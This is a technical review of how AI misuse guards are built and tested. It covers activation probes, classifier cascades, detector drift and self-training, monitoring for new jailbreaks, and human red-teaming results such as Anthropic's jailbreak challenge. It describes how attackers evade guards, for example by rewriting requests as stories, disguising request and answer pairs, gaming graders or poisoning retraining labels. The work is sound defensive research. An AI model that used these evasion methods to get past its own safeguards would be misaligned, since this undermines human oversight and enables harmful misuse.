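Here *v*<sub>j</sub> is the harm score of token *j* and *α*<sub>j</sub> is its attention weight. In the 10,000-token example, the highest-scoring window contains exactly the ten harmful tokens and scores 5, no matter how much text surrounds them. A single token with an accidentally high harm score has less effect than under MultiMax, unless its attention weight is also high.

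#### The tests and their weights

The training set had about 3,200 prompts, all short or made from short ones. The researchers deliberately made the test sets different. For the long tests, they surrounded short requests with code from public repositories. Cybersecurity experts wrote or chose many of the hard negatives. One hard negative is a question about how the 2017 Equifax breach worked, much like the student's question.

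To compare guards on one number, they took a weighted average of the error rates:

test error = Σ *w*<sub>i</sub> × error<sub>i</sub> / Σ *w*<sub>i</sub>.

The formula gives a weight of 50 to flagging ordinary traffic, 5 to missing attacks and 2 to flagging hard negatives. Each probe's threshold was chosen to minimise the same formula on separate validation data.

Although these weights penalize false positives more heavily, they still treat one missed attack as much worse than one false alarm, because they apply to rates and ordinary requests vastly outnumber attacks. With 100 cases of misuse per million exchanges, one more percentage point of false positives means about 10,000 more false alarms, while one more point of misses means one more missed attack. Weighting the false positive rate ten times as heavily as the miss rate therefore makes a missed attack as bad as about 1,000 false alarms.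 The examples in the theory section used a ratio of 100. The low weight for hard negatives works against the student, because wrongly flagging a question like hers counts only 1/25 as much as wrongly flagging an ordinary one.

The table gives the results for three probes and for Gemini 2.5 Flash with a prompt asking it to detect misuse:

| Test | Mean linear probe | Attention probe | Selected probe | Prompted Flash |
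|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Harmless requests flagged* | | | | |
| Ordinary, short | 1.05% | 0.3% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Ordinary, long | 0.5% | 0.0% | 1.23% | 0.7% |
| Hard negatives, short | 11.41% | 10.07% | 6.71% | 14.09% |
| Hard negatives, several messages | 8.20% | 3.28% | 11.48% | 19.67% |
| *Attacks missed* | | | | |
| Short | 13.69% | 9.98% | 8.58% | 8.58% |
| Long | 99.13% | 87.88% | 3.03% | 6.06% |
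| Several messages | 63.32% | 35.91% | 26.25% | 13.51% |
| Known jailbreaks | 70.48% | 2.40% | 2.41% | 8.74% |
| Rewritten as stories | 47.56% | 43.39% | 42.46% | 20.65% |
| **Test error** | 6.18% | 3.53% | 2.64% | 2.04% |

The dilution effect was clear on the long attacks. The mean probe missed almost all of them and the attention probe missed seven in eight, though both had caught most of the short ones. The selected probe missed 3% of the long attacks, but its false positive rate on long harmless requests was somewhat higher.

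Training on long requests also solves the problem. An attention probe trained this way missed only 1.34% of the long attacks and had a test error of 2.38%, better than the selected probe. But activations for requests of up to a million tokens don't fit in the memory of the chips used to train the probe, and training cost 22 times as much. The selected probe gets most of the same benefit by training on short examples.

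Kramár and colleagues also searched for designs with AlphaEvolve, a Google system that has a language model repeatedly rewrite programs and keeps the best ones. Starting from an attention probe, it tried about 2,500 variants and independently found a design related to MultiMax, with a test error of 2.53%. That error isn't meaningfully different from the selected probe's. When the researchers simulated repeating the whole training and selection process, each of the two designs did better about half the time, and both nearly always beat the simpler probes.

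The study may underestimate the simpler probes. On other datasets, a linear probe trained with Google's setup did much worse than an ordinary linear classifier from earlier work, which the researchers attributed to settings tuned for larger probes. They also used activations from a single layer in the middle of the model, whereas Cunningham and colleagues got their best results from all layers. The study therefore shows that averaging over the whole input is a bad idea, but not that linear probes in general fail on long inputs.

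### Probes against prompted language models

The text of the Google paper claims that one version of the probe outperforms every language model in the comparison. The main results contradict this. That version, which combines the selected probe's training with MultiMax scoring, has a test error of 2.50%. Prompted Flash has 2.04%, the lowest of all, and the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro has 2.21%. The only language model it beats is the smaller Flash-Lite, at 3.71%. (Applying one weight to each row of the table doesn't reproduce the published test errors, but that calculation also puts Flash first, with about 3.1% against 4.2% for the selected probe.)

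The claim may be left over from an earlier version of the analysis, in which misses had a weight of 1 instead of 5. With the earlier weights, the selected probe does have a lower error (0.88%) than Pro (0.94%) and Flash (1.32%). At 100 cases of misuse per million, the earlier weights make a missed attack as bad as about 200 false alarms.

The ranking changes because a probe has a threshold that can be adjusted, while a prompted model gives only a verdict. When misses count for less, the probe's threshold moves up. It then flags 0.21% of short ordinary requests instead of 0.7%, and misses 16.7% of short attacks instead of 8.6%. Flash makes the same mistakes however misses and false alarms are weighted. The researchers tried eight other prompts, some of which traded one kind of error for the other, but none was better on both.

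The two guards also have different strengths, which a single ranking does not show. The selected probe is better on hard negatives, long attacks and known jailbreaks, while Flash is better when the harmful purpose emerges over several messages or is hidden in a story. Some of these comparisons are uncertain because, judging from the percentages, there were only about 149 short hard negatives and 61 longer ones. The probe flagged seven of the 61 longer ones, and Flash flagged twelve.

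For a developer, the most important difference is probably cost. The probes cost over 10,000 times less to run than the language models, according to Kramár and colleagues, and the gap in test error is only 0.6 percentage points. But neither guard is accurate enough to block everything it flags. With 100 short attacks per million requests, the selected probe's error rates would produce about 91 correct flags and 7,000 false alarms, a precision of 1.3%. That is barely above the 1% at which blocking becomes worthwhile when a miss is as bad as 100 false blocks and nobody can undo the harm. It makes much more sense to use the probe's flags to select requests for a second check.

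### What a cascade saves

A cascade puts this into practice. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues give the cost per exchange as

cost = *c*<sub>1</sub> + *f* × *c*<sub>2</sub>,

where *c*<sub>1</sub> and *c*<sub>2</sub> are the costs of the two stages and *f* is the share of harmless traffic that the first stage passes on. They ignore harmful traffic because there is so little of it.

Cunningham and colleagues' first cascade used two language models. The first stage used about a third as much compute per exchange as the second and escalated about 10% of traffic. If the second stage uses 1 unit of compute per exchange, the cascade uses an average of 0.333 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.433 units. The first stage accounts for 0.333/0.433, or 77%, of this, which matches the share the paper reports. Even with no escalation, total compute would therefore have fallen by only 23%.

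The final system saves more compute by using a probe as the first stage. The probe itself needs almost no compute and escalates about 5.5% of live traffic, so the formula gives roughly 0.055. That is about an eighth of 0.433, which matches the eightfold reduction reported in the paper. According to Anthropic's summary, the whole system adds about 1% to the compute used for Claude Opus 4.

Some of the other published savings need qualification. The paper credits the first cascade with cutting costs by a factor of 5.4 compared with the earlier exchange classifier. A newer, more efficient second-stage model accounts for a factor of 3, so the cascade and the remaining changes account for only about 1.8. On the stored attacks, a cascade with a probe let through fewer attacks than the Haiku 4.5 guard on its own, at a hundredth of the cost. That cost implies that the cascade escalates about 1% of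 traffic. In practice the system escalates 5.5%, which still gives a large saving, about 18-fold, over running the second stage on everything.

#### One threshold or two

In Anthropic's final system, the probe can let an exchange pass but can't block it on its own. If the probe's score is above a threshold, the Haiku 4.5 guard also scores the exchange, and the system combines the two raw scores, weighting the probe 0.55 and the guard 0.45. A moderately high probe score can therefore decide the outcome when the guard's score is borderline.

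Kramár and colleagues give the probe more power. Their cascade has two thresholds, *τ*<sub>1</sub> and *τ*<sub>2</sub>:

- If the probe's score is at or below *τ*<sub>1</sub>, the system treats the request as harmless.
- If it is at or above *τ*<sub>2</sub>, the system treats the request as misuse.
- If it lies in between, a prompted language model decides.

If the system blocks whatever it treats as misuse, *τ*<sub>2</sub> turns the probe into a hard filter. This saves calls to the language model, but no second guard can correct the probe's confident false alarms.

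The researchers found the best thresholds by starting from a system that sends every request to the language model. They then gave requests to the probe one at a time, taking either the one it scored as most clearly harmless or the one it scored as most clearly misuse, whichever added less error per language model call saved. This sometimes lowers the error, because the probe is right about some requests that the language model gets wrong. The system with the lowest error needs no randomness, but for a budget between those of two resulting systems, one could choose randomly between them for each request. Kramár and colleagues advise caution about this, since an attacker could resubmit a request until the random choice lets it through.

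The best cascade of the selected probe and Flash had a lower error than either alone. The paper reports in one place that 8% of requests go to Flash, and in another that about 3% do. It also reports that a cascade can beat Flash at about a fiftieth of the cost, which by the formula means escalating about 2% of requests. Sending more requests to Flash than the best cascade does makes the results worse, because Flash then overrules the probe on cases that the probe handles better. The evidence for these findings is limited because the researchers drew the cost curves using the test data and most of the confidence intervals overlap.

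The Anthropic team had seen the same effect in 2025, when some cascades did slightly better than their second stage alone. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues explain that the two guards make different mistakes, so a first stage with a low threshold removes many of the second stage's false alarms and few of its correct flags. They doubt the advantage would hold up under deliberate attacks, because attackers could try to cause the kind of confident first-stage error that defeated Majhi and colleagues' word-count cascade.

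### Harm or familiar wording

A probe has access to much richer features than a word count, but it can still learn superficial patterns. *False Sense of Security* (2025) argues that probes rely on trigger words and on the way people phrase instructions. In one set of results, probes scored between 99% and 100% on four collections of malicious requests, but between 18% and 37% on cleaned versions that control for these patterns.

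Fomin found a much smaller drop, with AUC falling from 0.996 to 0.912 on unfamiliar datasets. The two results are compatible. A new collection of attacks usually shares some vocabulary and phrasing with the old ones, so a probe that relies on these can still do fairly well, but the cleaned collections remove that overlap. Real traffic probably falls in between, since most users who copy a jailbreak keep its wording, while a determined attacker can change it.

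Changing what the assistant computes before the probe reads its activations can help. David and Fomin (2026), in *Prompted to Discriminate*, added a short instruction after each user's message, telling the assistant to start its response by classifying the message as malicious or benign. The probe used the activations at the last token of the instruction. The system then removed the instruction from the model's working memory, so the answer to the user stayed the same. The method adds 29 tokens to each request.

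They tested the instruction on Llama, Qwen and Gemma, three families of open models, training the probes on some datasets and testing them on another. Average AUC rose by 3.8 points on Llama and 3.2 on Gemma, but by only 0.6 on Qwen, where the original probe had little room to improve. The gains were largest where the original probe was weakest. On HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests, AUC for Llama rose from 81 to 91. The instruction also helped in most tests of attention and MultiMax probes like those of Kramár and colleagues.

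The instruction worked about as well when it asked for the labels "A" and "B" and never mentioned harm. An unrelated fact about the ocean didn't help on Llama, though it helped a little on Gemma. The improvement on Llama therefore seems to come from asking the model to classify at all. Naming the real categories did help at a false positive rate of 1%, and performance at that rate matters more for blocking than average AUC does. David and Fomin, who work at the security company Zenity, don't claim that their probes detect harmfulness itself.

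Cunningham, Peng and colleagues tested an earlier version of this idea, with less convincing results. They added an instruction asking the assistant whether the request contained dangerous biological information. The resulting probe did about as well as one that used a moving average and no instruction, but it required an estimated 3% as much compute as the assistant, rather than 0.1%. David and Fomin found gains with a much shorter instruction, but developers would still need to check whether it helps with their own model.

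Even within Anthropic, researchers disagree about how well probes resist people trying to fool them. According to the company's 2026 summary, internal representations are much harder to manipulate than a model's final output. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues had warned that probes might be less robust under direct attack, partly because they are built into the model that the attacker is manipulating. The Google results support this warning to some extent. When another model rewrote each harmful request as a story, the selected probe missed 42% of them, twice as many as prompted Flash. Kramár and colleagues also acknowledge that their methods do not significantly reduce the success of attacks that adapt to the guard.

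## Time-stamped records: how guards age and how logs retrain them

Attacks also change from month to month, even when nobody is trying to beat a particular guard. Most tests can't measure how this affects a guard, because researchers pool prompts from different dates and split them at random into training and test data. Suppose someone posts a new jailbreak template in June and 40 people copy it. If 70% of the prompts go into training, the guard learns from about 28 copies and easily recognises the other 12 in the test data. A guard trained in May would have had no copies to learn from.

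Kan, McFadden and colleagues (2024), in *TESSERACT*, call this temporal bias. They study malicious Android apps, where training on one variant can help a detector recognize many related variants in the test data. When they put the apps in date order and corrected unrealistic shares of malware, the performance of well-known detectors fell by up to 50%.

In a date-ordered test, researchers train the detector and set its threshold on older data, then measure its errors on newer data. *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization* (2026) compares date-ordered and random splits for detectors of network attacks. A small neural network missed 0.1% of attacks with a random split and 3.8% with a date-ordered one. Its false positive rate rose from 1.0% to 1.6%, probably because harmless traffic had changed since the researchers set the threshold. *Beyond AUROC* (2026) warns that jailbreak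 detectors have the same problem. For an assistant, the same proportional rise, from 0.1% to 0.16%, would mean about 600 more false alarms per million exchanges.

New types of attack cause much larger losses than these. When the researchers left one type out of the date-ordered training data, the neural network caught only 18% of those attacks on average, and the best detector caught 70%. A guard may therefore cope with gradual change in familiar attacks but fail against a new kind, or the reverse.

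Few datasets allow such tests. *Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments* (2026) points out that most security benchmarks lack usable dates, and that no split of a single snapshot can reveal change over time. Holding out a whole dataset, as Fomin did, tests a guard on unfamiliar sources but not on later ones. The results of date-ordered tests also depend on the period tested. In one dataset examined in *Beyond the TESSERACT* (2025), every malware detector did significantly worse in 2016–2017 than in 2017–2018.

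### Ten months of dated jailbreaks

JailbreaksOverTime, a dataset by Piet and colleagues, covers ten months of 2023. Its harmless requests are real, dated prompts from WildChat. To remove hidden jailbreaks, the researchers had a language model answer the prompts, automatically checked the answers for toxicity, and read the 1,200 prompts that had produced toxic answers. They found 54 jailbreaks.

Most of the 3,900 jailbreaks have simulated dates. About 3,000 come from JailbreakChat, a website where users posted jailbreak templates and voted on them. The researchers collected 188 archived copies of the site and kept 76 exploits. They drew ten jailbreaks for each day, assuming that half of attackers choose templates with many votes and half choose templates that are gaining votes. The other 900 or so are dated posts from forums and prompt-sharing sites. The researchers discarded about two-thirds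 of the 2,674 posts they started with, mostly because they were stories written for a single purpose or weren't jailbreaks.

Each of the 76 exploits appears about 39 times on average, with a different harmful request each time. Many jailbreaks in the later months are probably repeats of an exploit from the training month, which makes the test easier. The dates are also approximate, because an exploit enters the simulation on the day its votes peaked, when people had already been using it for some time. Because the dataset is simulated, it doesn't record what attackers sent, but it is a reasonable model of how templates spread.

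The researchers trained a detector on the first month of data and left it unchanged. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, it missed 0.2% of jailbreaks at first and 5.5% nine months later. If there are 100 cases of misuse per million exchanges, that is about five more missed cases per million. The loss is modest, but the detector didn't exist in 2023, so these attackers had no reason to avoid it. Piet and colleagues attribute the change in jailbreaks to assistants starting to refuse the old ones. A guard that blocks people gives them another reason to change their wording, so its miss rate would probably rise faster.

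### Retraining a guard on its own verdicts

The obvious remedy is to label new prompts every week and retrain, but human labels are expensive. Piet and colleagues instead used self-training, in which the detector's own verdicts become the new labels:

1. People label the first month of prompts, and the researchers fine-tune a three-billion-parameter Llama model on them.
2. The detector classifies the next week's prompts.
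3. The researchers add these prompts to the training data, treating every verdict as correct.
4. They train a new detector on everything collected so far, and it classifies the following week.

This works if attacks change slowly. Suppose a jailbreak template gains a few new phrases each week. The current detector still recognises it from the old phrases and labels it a jailbreak, so the next detector learns the new phrases too. After several months the template may have little in common with the original, but no weekly change was large enough for the detector to miss it.

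At a false positive rate of 0.1%, the fixed detector missed about 4% of jailbreaks over the nine months, and weekly self-training reduced this to 0.3%. At a false positive rate of 1%, the fixed detector missed 2.0% and the self-trained one missed 0.2%. Weekly retraining with correct labels for every prompt did no better than self-training at either rate.

The method is less reliable than these results suggest. The table shows the share of jailbreaks missed at a false positive rate of 1% when the researchers varied the setup:

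| Setup | No retraining | Own verdicts | Correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| One month of initial labels, weekly retraining | 2.0% | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| One week of initial labels, weekly retraining | 2.0% | 2.5% | 0.2% |
| One week of initial labels, monthly retraining | 2.0% | 3.3% | 0.2% |
| One month, weekly, most of the model frozen | 3.6% | 4.4% | 0.1% |
| One month, weekly, smaller model (TinyLlama) | 6.5% | 5.4% | 0.3% |

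In three of the five setups, the detector retrained on its own verdicts did worse than a fixed detector that was never retrained. The researchers ran most of these experiments only once, and the fixed detector's miss rate varied by about two percentage points between runs in the main experiment, so the small differences may be noise. The gap between the last two columns is much less likely to be noise. Retraining with correct labels worked well in every row, so the failures come from wrong labels.

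Saving money on training can cause the same problem. When the researchers retrained the detector on only the half of the prompts it was least certain about, it missed 2.2% of jailbreaks instead of 0.2%. These prompts are the most likely to show how attacks are changing, but they are also the ones the detector is most likely to mislabel.

### How self-labels entrench errors

Malware researchers have seen self-training collapse. *ADAPT* (Alam, Piplai and Rastogi, 2025) describes DroidEvolver, a detector of malicious Android apps that updated itself with its own labels. It seemed to work until later researchers tested it with a realistic ratio of harmless to malicious apps. Training on its own wrong labels then made it produce more of them, and its performance fell suddenly. This is usually called self-poisoning. An improved version also deteriorated quickly when it relied only on its own labels,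 and *MORPH* (2024) reports that the updates to this version made it slightly worse than not updating it.

The ratio of misuse to harmless prompts matters for guards too. In JailbreaksOverTime, about one prompt in six is a jailbreak. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, the detector would wrongly label about 20 of the 19,650 harmless prompts as jailbreaks and correctly label nearly 3,900 prompts as jailbreaks. But if 100 in every million exchanges are misuse, the same error rate gives about 1,000 wrong labels and 100 correct ones. Ten in eleven of the new training examples labeled as jailbreaks would then be harmless, and the next detector would learn to flag more prompts like them. Self-training on real traffic therefore needs a much stricter standard for accepting labels than self-training on JailbreaksOverTime. Alam and colleagues accept a label only if the detector is confident enough, and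 they set separate confidence thresholds for malicious and harmless apps because malware changes faster.

Retraining can also teach the detector to keep missing an attack. If the detector labels a new kind of jailbreak harmless during the first week it appears, the retrained detector will have learned from dozens of examples that such prompts are harmless. Attackers might cause this deliberately by sending prompts meant to produce wrong labels. Piet and colleagues didn't test this, because they assume that attackers don't know about the detector. They also exclude attacks spread over several messages and jailbreaks written for a single harmful request, either of which might change at a different speed.

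### Active monitoring for new kinds of jailbreak

Piet and colleagues designed a second method, active monitoring, to catch jailbreaks that look nothing like earlier ones. It tests what a suspected jailbreak does instead of examining its wording:

1. An automatic check looks for harmful answers and discards all other exchanges.
2. A language model splits the request into a suspected exploit and its payload, which it does correctly about 95% of the time.
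3. The system combines the exploit with ten other harmful requests, each about a different kind of harm, and submits them to a test model that normally refuses all ten.
4. If the answers contain at least five kinds of harm, the system classifies the exploit as a jailbreak.

The system counts kinds of harm to separate reusable jailbreaks from other prompts that produce harmful answers. For example, a long violent story may lead the test model to continue it whatever the new request is. All ten answers would then be violent but would contain only one kind of harm, so the system would not count the story as a jailbreak.

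At a false positive rate of 1%, active monitoring missed 4.1% of the jailbreaks that had produced harmful answers. (One passage of the paper gives 4.1% as the share detected, but the results show it is the share missed.) Active monitoring missed 18.5% of all attempts because its first step discards failed attempts. On familiar jailbreaks, it is clearly worse than the self-trained detector.

It did much better than the self-trained detector on GCG and AutoDAN, two automated attack methods that don't occur in the dataset. Among the attacks that produced harmful answers, it caught 79% of those from GCG and 51% of those from AutoDAN, while the self-trained detector caught 14% and 10%. Most of its own misses occurred because the exploit was partly nonsense and the language model couldn't separate it from the payload.

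Active monitoring is a poor basis for automatic blocking. It can start only once an answer is finished, and it then needs ten more answers from the test model, so users would wait a long time. It also adds many false alarms. When the researchers let it overrule the self-trained detector on prompts that the detector had passed, the share of jailbreaks missed fell from 0.2% to 0.1% and the false positive rate rose from 1.0% to 1.1%. If there were 100 cases of misuse per million exchanges, this would catch one more case in every ten million exchanges and flag about 10,000 more harmless exchanges.

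In offline analysis, no user is waiting for a response, and reviewers can group flagged exchanges that share a template and judge each template once. A miss also matters less, because if a jailbreak works and becomes popular, the system has many more chances to detect it. It doesn't get those chances when an attacker invents a jailbreak, uses it once for something very dangerous and never shares it. Once reviewers have confirmed a new jailbreak, they can add it to the detector's training data.

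*Detecting Unseen Jailbreak Sources* (Qian, Cui and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that looks for new attack methods in a series of prompts. It compares the assistant's activations on each prompt with its activations on known attacks, and averages the results over the last ten prompts. If even the closest known method fits poorly three times in a row, the system raises an alarm and sends every later prompt in the series to stricter review. This version detected 46% of new methods, while one that used the whole history of the series detected 65%. Adding either version to an existing guard raised the share of originally successful jailbreaks that were caught by 7 to 10 percentage points.

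However, the method assumes that the series consists of attacks, so something else must first separate them from ordinary traffic. Earlier attacks also keep influencing the result until the series includes about a dozen prompts from the new attack method, and a successful attacker may not need that many.

### Training on variants of a new attack

Developers may have only one example of a new jailbreak to learn from. Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024), in *Rapid Response*, proposed having a language model write variants of it. For each of the six attack strategies they tested, a model summarised how the example worked and then wrote about 1,000 similar attacks with other harmful requests. The researchers fine-tuned Llama Guard 2 on these variants and on harmless prompts from WildChat, and chose a threshold that kept the refusal rate about the same.

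After one example of each strategy, the success rate of further attacks fell by 99.6% for attacks of the same form and by 93.6% for altered forms, such as the same strategy with a different code. Averaged over both kinds of attack, 12% succeeded when the guard had trained only on the original examples, and about 1.3% when it had also trained on the variants. Automatically written text patterns also worked well on the original forms, but much less well on the altered ones.

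The altered forms still use a strategy the guard has seen, and the researchers chose them in advance, so the test doesn't show what happens when attackers study the retrained guard. It also assumes that someone can identify successful jailbreaks afterwards. Peng and colleagues caution that rapid response may be inadequate if a single answer can cause serious harm. Under the decision rule, rapid response works when *d*, the share of harm that later action can prevent, is high.

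#### Two successors

Later systems try to automate more of this process. *AdaptiveGuard* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2025) describes a guard that measures how far each prompt is from its training data, treats distant prompts as possible new attacks and makes a small update after each one. It needed a median of two updates to reach its best performance on a new kind of attack. To show why updates matter, the researchers also tested Llama Guard, which caught 72% of 100 plainly harmful requests but only 12% to 50% when they disguised the same requests with three jailbreak methods.

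The researchers simulated these waves of attacks by transforming stored prompts, and they updated the guard only on harmful prompts. In an earlier step, the guard had also classified roughly 3% to 4% of ordinary prompts as unusual, and the experiment doesn't show what would happen if it learned from those. One of the ten attacks translates harmful requests into Zulu. After its updates, the guard caught nearly all of these requests, but the researchers didn't test it on harmless Zulu, so it may simply have learned to flag the language.

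*Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that has updated a commercial guard since April 2026. The guard belongs to Sangfor, a Chinese security company that employs some of the researchers. When staff confirm a new threat, they supply at least 30 examples. Language models then write about 4,000 training examples, half harmful and half harmless. The system keeps every example that the current guard misclassifies or classifies with low confidence, plus some easy ones. It trains a new guard on these and on the examples kept from all earlier rounds. It deploys the new guard only if F1 is at least 0.95 on the new threat and has not fallen by more than 0.05 on any earlier threat.

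The harmless half matters because new threats can also cause false alarms. Before its update for role-play jailbreaks, Sangfor's guard caught 97% of them but also flagged 67% of harmless role-play. Afterwards it caught about the same share of jailbreaks and flagged only 1.7% of harmless role-play. The original guard caught only 43% of requests for help with gambling. Weekly self-training would have labelled the other 57% harmless. Piet and colleagues expect self-training to fail on sudden changes like this.

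An update takes 16 to 24 hours, down from 40 to 90 when staff did the work by hand, and needs about two hours of human effort. In two months the system dealt with 14 of 15 new threats. The exception was an attack in a language for which the models wrote poor training data. These are the company's own figures, and they measure update time only from when staff begin to confirm the threat. An attack could go unnoticed for much longer before that. The system also handles only single requests or single exchanges, so it wouldn't learn from an attack spread over a long conversation.

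### What people still have to supply

Ming and colleagues kept human confirmation for updates, rather than letting the system start them itself, to make the system harder to poison. Yang and colleagues' guard shows another reason for this step. When Ming and colleagues tested that guard on Sangfor's threats, its detector of unusual prompts never flagged two new categories of misinformation, because the wording was ordinary. Sangfor instead compares the meaning of prompts with the training data and looks for clusters of at least 30 unfamiliar ones. Staff then decide whether a cluster is a new harm, a harmless change in what customers ask, or noise. A cluster's distance from the old data can't settle this, since a new hobby and a new fraud may be equally unfamiliar.

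People also have to make decisions when the rules change. Piet and colleagues assume that the correct label for a prompt never changes. But a company that starts to forbid gambling advice has to relabel old prompts, and retraining a guard on its earlier verdicts will reinforce the old policy.

Finally, someone has to check the guard against labels it didn't produce, because comparing it with its own verdicts can't reveal its mistakes. A random sample of recent traffic, labelled by people, can show whether the false positive rate has changed, but is a very inefficient way to find misses. If 100 in a million exchanges are misuse and the guard misses half of them, reviewers would have to read about 20,000 unflagged exchanges to find one. They will find more by reading the exchanges the guard is unsure about and those selected by active monitoring or clustering, provided the company still has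 them. *MORPH* gives some evidence that this helps, because human labels for selected apps reduced self-poisoning in its malware detector. Reviewers still need some random samples, because none of these methods reliably selects an attack that looks ordinary and happens only a few times.

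## Human red-teaming of complete systems

Unlike a stored set of attacks, a person can try something else after a guard blocks an attempt. Sharma and colleagues reran a random tenth of the prompts people had written to attack an early version of the guards. About 16% got a harmful answer from a model with no training in refusal, 14% from a model trained to refuse, and 0.5% from that model with both guards. If every attempt had an independent 0.5% chance, an attacker would have an even chance of succeeding at least once in about 138 attempts. Real attempts aren't independent, because people notice which wordings get further and build on them.

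An improved version of the guards let through even fewer of these prompts, but Sharma and colleagues caution that this result may not be representative because nobody had been trying to beat that version. Human red-teaming addresses this by having people attack the version being tested, with the assistant, its guards and the surrounding software all in place.

### Questions, grading and prizes

In Anthropic's recent tests, participants receive eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons and look for a universal jailbreak, a single method that makes the guarded assistant answer all of them. Sharma and colleagues focus on universal jailbreaks because making such a weapon takes many steps, and a novice would need reliable, detailed help with most of them. In their illustrative model, an attacker has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each step and otherwise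 gets partial information. If partial information were useless, the attacker would complete a ten-step process only about 0.6% of the time (0.6<sup>10</sup>). This calculation assumes the steps are independent and equally hard, which they probably aren't.

Grading works by comparison with an unguarded model:

1. A model without safeguards answers each question.
2. A language model turns those answers into a rubric, a list of the key pieces of information.
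3. A grader counts how many of them the participant's answer contains.

Cunningham and colleagues define a high-risk vulnerability as an attack that gets harmful answers to more than five of the eight questions. An answer counts as harmful if it scores at least half as much as the unguarded model's. This definition partly addresses an objection from the software developer Simon Willison (2025), who was disappointed that Anthropic had set a single universal jailbreak as the goal. He thought jailbreaks that worked on only some of the questions would also reveal worrying gaps.

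The rubric measures danger only roughly, because it does not reliably separate general knowledge from usable instructions. In most of the highest-scoring reports in the 2025 study, participants exploited the grading by asking a milder version of the question or by getting a very long answer that collected points through volume. Sharma and colleagues believe many of these answers were much less useful than their scores suggest.

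### The 2025 study and the public challenge

Sharma and colleagues ran their study through HackerOne, a company that runs reward programmes for finding security flaws. They invited 405 of 800 applicants, and 183 actively participated. These participants had ten questions rather than eight and could earn up to $15,000 for a jailbreak. They knew how the system was built, and for most of the study they could resubmit once after learning which answers had passed.

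Participants submitted 113 reports and earned $95,000 in total, but nobody answered all ten questions. Nine reports answered more than six questions at half the unguarded model's level of detail. At the full level of detail, no report answered more than five. The researchers estimate that participants spent 4,720 hours on the effort (90% confidence interval 3,242 to 7,417), based on usage logs adjusted to match the hours participants reported.

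The guards in this study refused about 44% of ordinary Claude traffic, so Anthropic could not have used them in a product. Participants found no universal jailbreak, but one may still have existed. If they found one every 1,600 hours on average, they would still have about a 5% chance of finding none in 4,720 hours.

In February 2025, Anthropic opened a guarded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet to the public for a week and challenged people to make it answer eight questions about chemical weapons. According to Anthropic's 2025 post on the challenge, nobody got answers to all eight in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two. One used a universal jailbreak, and another used one that Anthropic considered borderline universal. The other two used several separate jailbreaks, according to HackerOne's *How Anthropic’s Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test*. Anthropic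 paid the four a total of $55,000.

The usual figures for the challenge are 339 participants, more than 300,000 chats and about 3,700 hours, but these cover only people who passed at least one question. Anthropic puts the total at 13,960 users, more than 800,000 chats and over 10,000 hours. The participants who passed every question make up 1.2% of the smaller group and 0.03% of all users. Neither percentage measures the guard well, because an attacker who succeeds once may be able to share the attack with others.

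Anthropic points out that the challenge was easier than a real attack in two ways. An automated grader told participants at once whether an answer was good enough, whereas someone making a weapon would have to test the instructions. Anthropic also left the guards unchanged all week, whereas in normal use it could investigate accounts that kept triggering them and retrain the guards.

### Judging an answer together with its request

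Both tests used separate guards for requests and answers. In later testing, Cunningham and colleagues found that attackers could arrange a request and its answer so that each looked harmless on its own. Their exchange classifier is meant to catch such attacks. It first scores the request, as an input guard does. As the assistant writes, it then scores each new batch of tokens together with the request and the earlier part of the answer. The system stores the guard's computations for earlier text so that it doesn't have to repeat them for every batch.

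This helps because the user has to be able to understand a disguised answer. If the user tells the assistant how to disguise it, the guard can read those instructions in the conversation, but it still has to recognise the disguise.

Cunningham and colleagues used their ordinary input classifier to judge whole exchanges, with no new training method, and dropped the separate output classifier. This increased compute by about 50%, because the input classifier is a larger model than the output classifier it replaced.

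Attackers who disguise their requests to get past the guard may also receive worse answers than ordinary users would. When the researchers applied two disguises to a test of very hard science questions, the accuracy of Claude Opus 4 fell from 74% to 49% with one and 32% with the other. But the large difference between the two suggests to Cunningham and colleagues that attackers could find other disguises that reduce accuracy less.

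### Results for four systems

Cunningham and colleagues had human red-teamers test four systems. The cascade in the table uses two language models, and the final system uses an activation probe followed by a language model. The last two columns are calculated from the published counts.

| System | High-risk vulnerabilities | Attempts | Rate per million attempts | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
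| Separate input and output guards | 13 | 695,000 | 18.7 | 10.0–32.0 |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 8.8 | 1.1–32.0 |
| Two-stage cascade | 5 | 569,000 | 8.8 | 2.9–20.5 |
| Final system | 1 | 198,000 | 5.1 | 0.1–28.1 |

The intervals treat each count as a Poisson variable, the standard model for rare events that occur independently at a constant average rate. If the expected number of vulnerabilities is *λ*, the probability of finding *k* is

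P(*k*) = e<sup>−*λ*</sup> *λ*<sup>*k*</sup> / *k*!

For the final system, *k* is 1. With *λ* = 5.57, the probability of finding one vulnerability or none is e<sup>−5.57</sup> × (1 + 5.57), or 2.5%. With *λ* = 0.025, the probability of finding at least one is also 2.5%. The 95% interval for *λ* therefore runs from 0.025 to 5.57, and dividing these limits by 198,000 attempts gives the rates in the table.

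The intervals for the separate guards and the final system overlap between 10 and 28 per million. Intervals can overlap even when there is good evidence of a difference, so it is better to compare the systems directly. The final system received 22% of the combined attempts on the two systems. If both were equally robust, there would be about a 15% chance that at most one of the 14 vulnerabilities would be in the final system. The results are therefore only weak evidence that the final system is more robust. If it had received 695,000 attempts and kept the same rate, it would have had three or four vulnerabilities, and the chance of so few if both systems were equally robust would be about 2%.

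Even these intervals are probably too narrow. The Poisson model treats attempts as independent, but one person may send thousands of them and then find several related vulnerabilities. A single very skilled participant could change the result of a campaign.

An attempt also takes little effort, and the amount varies. The final system received 198,000 attempts in an estimated 1,736 hours, or about 114 an hour. To exclude people who weren't seriously attacking, the researchers counted only users whose requests the guard refused more than 5% of the time. The number of attempts in the table therefore depends partly on the guard's own verdicts, and someone who learned to evade it reliably might not be counted.

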